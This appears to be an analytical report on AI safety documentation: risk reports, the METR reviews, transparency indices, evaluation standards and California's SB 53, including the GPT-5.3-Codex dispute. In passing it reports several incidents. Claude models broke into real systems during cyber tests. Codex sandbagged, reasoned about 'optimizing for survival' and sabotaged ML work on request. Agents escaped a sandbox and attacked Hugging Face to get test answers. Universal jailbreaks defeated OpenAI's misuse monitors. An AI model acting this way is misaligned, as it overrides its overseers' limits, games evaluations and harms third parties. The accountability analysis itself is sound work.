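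In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

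The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating itself. Good safeguards that contain a model may also keep a more capable successor safe, but if the model is safe because it can't yet do much damage, each improvement makes the rating less reassuring. Readers who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this distinction.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of a redacted report can't tell whether a gap hides a trade secret or bad news, but a reviewer with private access can at least say whether the missing evidence supports or weakens the report's claims.

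The October review also had limits. METR calls it relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions, but even an unused veto is a problem because the public might not learn about a review that a company blocked.

In November, METR published a more extensive investigation, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the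 private version, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

Even this investigation gave readers little evidence they could check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The public therefore has to trust METR about the redacted evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

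Preparing for a review can also turn up problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth incident in August, while assembling material for METR, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

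In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had described both problems in earlier system cards. The cards had therefore given readers some warning about how the models might behave, but they could not show whether a particular test environment was properly sealed off from the internet.

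### What page counts measure

The Fable 5 card has 319 pages. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reportedly has about 77, and Google's for Gemini 3 about 26. Page counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies, partly because they cover different material. Google put Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous-capability results in a separate report, and OpenAI also publishes safety results as web pages, which have no fixed length. Anthropic's total leaves out its risk reports.

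The contents lists of Anthropic's two cards show where the pages go.

| Subject | Mythos Preview, pages | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons, automated research and other catastrophic risks | 31 | 42 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 12 |
| Alignment | 91 | 119 |
| Model welfare | 39 | 34 |
| Capability benchmarks | 15 | 56 |
| Everything else | 62 | 56 |
| Total | 245 | 319 |

More than half of the 74 extra pages are about capability benchmarks, the subject that launch announcements already cover best. Each card describes the training data and process in four short paragraphs. DeepSeek's R1 paper is much shorter but far more informative about training, though not about safety.

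Length also makes contradictions easier to miss. For 16 days, the Fable card listed alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body. Anthropic fixed this on June 25. It also corrected the description of BenchCAD, a benchmark for computer-aided design, which included a grading change that had not been applied to the published scores. Only Anthropic could have found this second mistake, since comparing passages in the card would not have revealed it.

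Samadi (2026) proposes in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that system cards be judged by whether readers can follow the reasoning from a test result to a safety claim and then to the decision to release. This is a better standard than length. The biology section of the Fable card does well by it because it includes evidence against its own conclusion, but the alignment summary does worse because it omits an outside tester's most awkward result.

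Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees the documents as part of a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises the standard for its rivals by showing what is possible. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that when critics attacked the company's record in October 2026, Amodei counted its extensive reports and cards among the costly things it had done for safety. Google's documents have grown since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but new laws may explain this as well as Anthropic's example does.

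The better argument for long cards is that they give critics evidence they can use. Simula took the sevenfold increase from Anthropic's own card, and readers can see the change in the biology threshold only because the company printed both definitions. Anthropic could keep that benefit and answer much of Simula's complaint by opening each card with a list of every safety test on which the new model did worse than the previous one.

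## Scoring disclosure: the Foundation Model Transparency Index and evaluation cards

People choosing between models have to compare several companies' cards, which is harder than reading one. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 cards totaling about 476,000 words, or about 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. They found that companies often run different tests. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. On some familiar benchmarks, the leading models score so close to the maximum that the differences mean little. Companies then move to harder benchmarks, which prevents direct comparison with earlier models.

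Some researchers have tried to help by scoring companies on how much they disclose, and others by specifying what a developer should report with each test result.

### How the Transparency Index works

The best-known score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on. The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the data, computation and labour behind a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the company discloses the size of its training data, and another is whether it names the outside groups that tested the model before deployment.

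For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report on its flagship model. Seven agreed. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average score by 9.7 points.

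The score partly measures how much effort a company puts into the Index. The six companies that didn't write their own reports averaged 25 points, while those that did averaged 54. These companies can publish facts that no outsider could have found, but companies that decline may also be more secretive in general. On six indicators that anyone could check from public material, the gap was smaller, 4.6 points to 3.5.

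### Whether transparency fell in 2025

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Mean score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' own reports, six compiled by the researchers | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. Once companies could submit reports, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

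The fall of 17 points in 2025 is even harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged. Another 55 were new, and the other 36 were modified, merged or split versions of old ones. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. Some became stricter in 2025. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for.

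The list of companies had also changed, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points. The mean for the nine companies in both editions fell only from about 55 to 49, so roughly two thirds of the drop in the overall average came from scoring different companies.

Those nine companies' scores also moved in different directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Mistral's 2024 flagship model had open weights and its 2025 flagship did not, so its two scores are for different kinds of release.

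The unchanged indicators are better evidence of a real decline. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither disclosed the equivalent fact in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive, but the two averages can't be used to measure how much the industry's transparency changed.

### The worst subjects

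Companies scored lowest on disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they earned 15% of the available points. They earned 25% on how much people use their models and for what, 26% on computation and 29% on their models' impact. DeepSeek, which scored 32 in total, fits the pattern described in the previous sections. It had the third-best score on computation but earned nothing on usage, impact or monitoring after release.

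Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its benchmarks. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

### An automated score

The 2025 Index took its team a year. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) tried to automate the work in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They first examined documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Developers put information about using a model under 97 different headings, which makes it hard to find the same facts in two cards.

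Mamirov and colleagues then wrote a weighted checklist that gives 25% of the score to safety evaluations and 20% to critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. For each item, their program searches the web for evidence, and three language models decide by majority vote whether the item is detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. The largest gap was in tests for deception, which are worth four points per model. The 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (invented facts) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

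xAI's 80% is surprising because it tied for last place in the Index with 14 points. Part of the explanation is timing. The Index team scored Grok 3, whereas the Atlas researchers reviewed documents for Grok 4.1, by which time xAI was publishing model cards. But one of the Atlas's charts also puts Meta at about 80%, and Meta scored 31 in the Index. Both teams looked at Llama 4, so the choice of questions and weights probably explains much of that gap.

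Automated scoring may also be too generous. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on six companies, it found more information than the human team on 8 to 17 indicators per company. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and experts had to sort through it. The Atlas instead relies on a vote among language models to judge relevance.

### What these scores miss

Neither score measures how late documentation is published. The Index has an indicator for publishing risk tests at release, but a company scores zero on it whether its report is three weeks late or never appears. The Atlas gives half a percentage point for stating the model's release date and nothing for when the documents came out. Scored that way in September 2025, Grok 4 would have received full credit for a card published 42 days after the model's release.

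A complete document can also contain errors. In its revised Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI apparently pasted one benchmark's results into another's row. A scorer who checked only whether the card reported a result for the second benchmark would have marked both versions the same. To catch the mistake, the scorer would have had to compare the two versions or rerun the test.

The third problem is coverage. The Index considers one flagship model per company, so OpenAI's decision not to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 could not affect its score. The Atlas's program collects evidence from across the web, including blog posts, and could easily attribute GPT-5.4 Thinking's results to GPT-5.4 Pro. A detailed card for the downloadable Maverick would also earn full marks, even though Meta's best-known score came from a different version. Recording the publication date and the exact version tested would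 improve either method with little extra work.

### Whether documentation changes behaviour

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examines model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. About 43% of the site's 75,000 models had cards, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation, while 74% had one on training.

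The download figures alone don't show that cards attract users, since the developers of popular models may simply write more documentation. The researchers therefore ran an experiment. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. The estimated effect is

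(change for models with new cards) − (change for the control group)

The researchers added the cards in two batches. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards and 2.4% without them, so the effect was about zero. In the second batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% range 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the control group too. With one positive and one null result from 42 models, we can say only that a good card may increase downloads.

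Little of this applies to frontier launches. The new cards explained what obscure models did, whereas a new GPT or Claude model launches with an announcement and press coverage. Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a safety document works, because a card that reveals a serious flaw should sometimes discourage people from downloading the model. The experiment also measured the behavior of users, not developers.

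By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models' weights from theft had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some of them because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the comparison is rough.

Companies can also refuse to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Customers may influence disclosure more than researchers do. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want this information because they take on some of the model's risks.

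### Evaluation Cards: what should accompany a score

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a public database to help readers judge particular benchmark claims, which a company-wide score doesn't do. The database covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It combines facts about the benchmark, the test run and the model, mostly collected automatically from existing sources.

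The database identifies every score by up to five levels: the benchmark family, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH refers to its accuracy on the advanced problems in one version, MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis. The database then runs four checks.

| Check | Question | Main information needed |
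| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Randomness setting and maximum answer length; for agents, also the harness, plan and limits |
| Completeness | Is there enough documentation to interpret the result? | 28 fields, including the benchmark's purpose, scoring and known limits |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Whether the source is the developer, an outsider or both |
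| Comparability | Do different reports agree? | Scores and settings from at least two reports |

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one field needed to rerun the test. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. Outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings for these and developers none. These figures may slightly understate what developers disclose, because the database could miss a setting that appears only in a footnote to a system card.

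For 98.2% of all pairings, only one party had reported a score. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 52% of those their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences will be due to chance, because the same 5% threshold applies to a benchmark with 30 questions and one with 3,000. Still, readers needed a comparability warning beside OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra and Sol, which came from different harnesses.

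### STREAM: reporting chemical and biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a more detailed standard for a narrower purpose. It covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat the test relates to, an example question, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
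- the number and type of questions, and how people or programs graded the answers
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how testers tried to get the best performance from the model
- the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions
- the performance of human experts, or a reason for leaving it out
- the conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and any notable disagreements

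Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of the standard's creators, then applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For each developer's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19.

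A single omission could change how a result looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. One of those comparisons is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

The answer format affected whether o3 appeared to improve on its predecessor, o1. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later required the models to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

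None of the three reports included an example question, fully described how testers prompted the model, or specified which results would have changed the company's conclusion. In November 2026, Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 card still lacked the last of these.

### A worked example: Grok 4.5 in virology

SpaceXAI's July 2026 card for Grok 4.5 reports a score on the same virology test. The table applies selected fields from the two proposals to that claim.

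| Field | What SpaceXAI reported |
| --- | --- |
| Who ran the test | SpaceXAI; the card names no outside safety testers |
| Model version | The final deployed version, unless stated otherwise |
| Safeguards during the test | Off, according to the revision of July 20 |
| Score | 65.5% |
| Human baseline | Blank |
| Score that would indicate a dangerous capability | Blank |
| Conclusion | Knowledge is "solid but sub-threshold" |

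SpaceXAI could have filled in each of the two blanks with one line. The Grok 4.20 card already included the human baseline of 22%, and SpaceXAI must have had some threshold in mind to say that the model was below it.

### Objections from developers

Companies gave the Index team several reasons for not taking part, including that staff were too busy. Reuel and colleagues accept that forms are a burden, and they fill in their cards automatically because earlier checklists duplicated work and few people used them. But effort is a weak excuse for omitting most of STREAM's fields, because a developer that has run a test already knows how many questions it had and which model version it used. Good human baselines can be expensive to obtain, though for public benchmarks someone else has often already collected them.

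Security is a better reason to withhold some details. A sample question about weaponising a virus could help an attacker, and a published question can end up in training data. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers remove sensitive details, show the full version to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report. Readers must then trust the reviewer, as they do when METR examines evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

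For 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. Google argued that exact figures for training computation and model size, combined with other disclosures, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers. IBM disclosed nearly everything, scoring 95 points, and stayed in business. But its flagship was a small model that cost about $10 million, so IBM probably had fewer secrets worth protecting. The case for secrecy is much weaker for test results, because a rival learns very little from an error bar or a human baseline.

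Any checklist can also reward form over substance. In the Index, a company can earn a point for energy use by stating that its cloud provider has the figure and naming the provider. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' examples. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies could concentrate on the most heavily weighted parts of their checklist. STREAM assesses only how well a developer reports a test, not whether the test is any good. A developer could meet every criterion with a benchmark too easy to show whether a model is dangerous, though readers would have enough detail to notice.

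## California's SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required developers of very large models to publish a report on each one by the day they deploy it. Companies can more easily ignore a researcher's checklist, and most of those that the Transparency Index team contacted in 2025 declined to write a report for the team.

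Within six weeks, a watchdog group publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had published a detailed system card on time, and the group found much of its evidence there.

SB 53 is a milder version of a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required safety testing of some models before release. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". In the opening findings of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

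### Who has to publish

The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A common rule of thumb for the original run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. Reinforcement learning that added an eighth to the total would push it over. (For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only those parameters count in the formula.)

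The leading developers seldom disclose either number, so outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a new commercial model and may be unable to tell whether it needs a report. The legislature seems to have expected this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify.

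A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SpaceX's revenue therefore counts towards SpaceXAI's total.

### What the report must contain

| Content | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Website, contact method and release date | Required | Required |
| Languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use | Required | Required |
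| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Not required | Required |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Not required | Required |
| Other steps taken under the safety framework | Not required | Required |
| Capability benchmark scores | Not required | Not required |
| Training data and methods | Not required | Not required |

A smaller developer could fit everything the law requires on half a page. A large developer has to summarise its risk assessments, but only for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, certain crimes committed by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control. The law does not require ordinary safety scores, like those OpenAI left out when it launched GPT-4.1.

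Under SB 53, a developer can advertise first place on a coding benchmark without including the result, the harness or the number of attempts in its transparency report. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks, so it would probably not have applied to Meta's use of a rating from an experimental version of Maverick or to the confusion over o3's two FrontierMath scores.

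A developer can put the required information in a system card or model card instead of a separate report. It can also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This description at least tells readers of a long document that something is missing, but it helps less with a short one, because a company that writes a brief summary may have nothing to redact.

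### When the report is due

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, which the law defines as letting anyone outside the company use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software. The White House and Seoul pledges had no such deadline, so critics struggled to show that Google had broken them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and had covered that model, Google would have had to publish a report by launch day, 22 days earlier than it did.

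Google would have had difficulty relying on the exception for access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate a model, because it was offering the product to college students across the country. The exception fits the anonymous variants on Arena much better, since developers put them there to be compared with other models.

The rule also applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but the law doesn't define the term. Each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI therefore has considerable freedom to decide whether a Pro setting needs its own report, but it must publish its criteria and follow them.

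### Penalties

Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks and comply with them. This is probably the law's most important effect on launch documents, because it makes a voluntary promise legally binding. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

Section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code sets penalties for missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect penalties. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the section doesn't specify whether a report six days late counts as one violation or six.

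For the biggest companies, even several such penalties would be small. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project in spring 2026, compared the maximum penalty with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion and with Anthropic's annual revenue, then reportedly approaching $20 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public finding that a company had broken a safety law might harm the company more than the fine.

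The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one must publish its half page but faces no penalty under the act if it doesn't. Employees of a smaller developer who work on critical safety risks are still protected from punishment for reporting a violation, and they can sue if the developer punishes them. The legislature also preserved remedies under other laws. California's unfair competition law allows suits over unlawful business practices, so the state might be able to use it against a smaller developer, but that would be a new legal argument.

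This gap may affect few companies, since training at this scale is expensive and affiliates' revenue counts toward a developer's total. The most likely example is a well-funded start-up that has trained a huge model but has little revenue so far.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is dated the same day. Two outside firms, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested a "near-final, representative version". The American and British government institutes had early access.

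GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI said in the model's card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks. Chief executive Sam Altman was less careful on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'", as quoted by Fortune (2026).

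GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as the previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, on two of the three cybersecurity benchmarks. There was little change on professional hacking puzzles, and the score on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, rose from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges, so the difference is about one challenge. The clearest improvement was on Cyber Range, a set of attacks on simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries.

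Irregular's results were less dramatic. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 53% on evading detection. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well on all three, at 100%, 80% and 53%, though Irregular ran it in a different harness. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning across several stages of an attack. This evidence made a precautionary rating reasonable, but it did not show that the model had suddenly become much better at hacking.

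OpenAI also disclosed weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse. People it had asked to attack its monitoring system found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six test prompts. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests, with up to 200 tries per prompt. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it could detect and ban people who used such jailbreaks.

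### The allegation

The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against misalignment, which stop a model from acting against its developer, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. These differ from safeguards against misuse, which stop customers from using a model to attack others. A model that is good at hacking is better equipped to sabotage research or copy itself, so a developer may need safeguards against misalignment even while only its own staff are using the model.

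The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If so, OpenAI would have violated SB 53, which penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, even though it published the model card on time.

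The card supports the factual part of this claim. OpenAI wrote that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model only asynchronously, meaning that it reviewed the model's actions after they had happened. It acknowledged that such monitoring can't prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it justifies its safeguards.

OpenAI argued that it didn't need those safeguards yet. In a note in the same section, it said it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any model rated High in cybersecurity needed safeguards during internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over long periods. It promised to make this explicit in a future version of the framework.

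That reading rests on a sensible idea, that a model that can break into a computer but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to manage a secret campaign against its developer. But critics denied that the original text was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it looked as if OpenAI was blaming the criteria instead of admitting that it had not followed or updated its plan. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the language clear. OpenAI admitted that the text could give the stricter impression, so their reading is at least plausible.

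### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, its defence holds only if the model lacks long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this capability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. But OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

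Other passages in the card also weaken the defence. In the Cyber Range results, OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The American institute found that the model kept making progress on difficult security problems after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage challenges in CyScenarioBench, which supports the defence. OpenAI hadn't said what level of autonomy would trigger the safeguards, and it acknowledged that it had no robust threshold.

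The card also has some evidence on whether the model would misuse such abilities. OpenAI said its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research broadly agreed that covert misbehaviour was rare, but found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival". The model was also much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at sabotaging machine-learning work when told to, with a best-of-ten score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66. Apollo warned that gains like this could weaken safety arguments based on what a model is unable to do, which is the kind of argument OpenAI makes about autonomy.

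### How the law would apply

Under SB 53, a large developer may not make a materially misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, but it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation on launch day, which would help it on this point.

That defence doesn't cover the duty to comply with the framework. If the Attorney General sued over that duty, a court would have to decide what the framework required in February 2026, and sincere confusion might only reduce the penalty. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 would have allowed this, because a company can change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification. OpenAI instead announced its interpretation in that model's card.

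The case also shows that companies can have an incentive to disclose less. SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments and of the steps a company took under its framework. It doesn't clearly require the company to admit that monitoring fell short of the standard for a Safeguards Report, or to note ambiguous wording. A shorter card might still have met the reporting rule and given OpenAI's critics much less evidence to cite.

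A company can also reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to choose them well. Gallagher agrees that lawmakers shouldn't write technical standards but wants an independent body to write them, as in financial accounting. The Codex dispute supports that proposal, because even a company that wants to keep its promises has a reason to interpret them narrowly just before a launch.

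### What the Attorney General has done

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. The office has since taken OpenAI to court over a different matter.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a research environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to KQED, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test they were trying to pass. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

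The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's definitions help explain why. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, and OpenAI was still testing these models. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but most kinds of incident the law defines involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining kind involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

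In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, though it had not supported the law until after Newsom signed it. The request is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's argument in February that its framework did not yet require full safeguards for internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. The July incident showed that capable models can misbehave inside the company, a risk the Midas Project had raised, but it involved different models and so doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about Codex.

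California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in mid-November. In his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

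On its title page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. If the state wins on that point, companies will have a reason to be careful about every safety claim they make publicly, including those in documents that SB 53 doesn't require.

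None of these steps concerns a late report. The most obvious candidate for one is Grok 4.5, whose card appeared six days after its launch in July. If the model is above the computing threshold, SpaceXAI missed the deadline unless it had already published the required information elsewhere, even on a plain web page. Both conditions are hard to check from outside, and only the company may know how much computing was used to train the model.

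The advocacy group ARI had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Codex allegation followed that pattern, as it came from a small private group that compared a system card with a framework and made its findings public.

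### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

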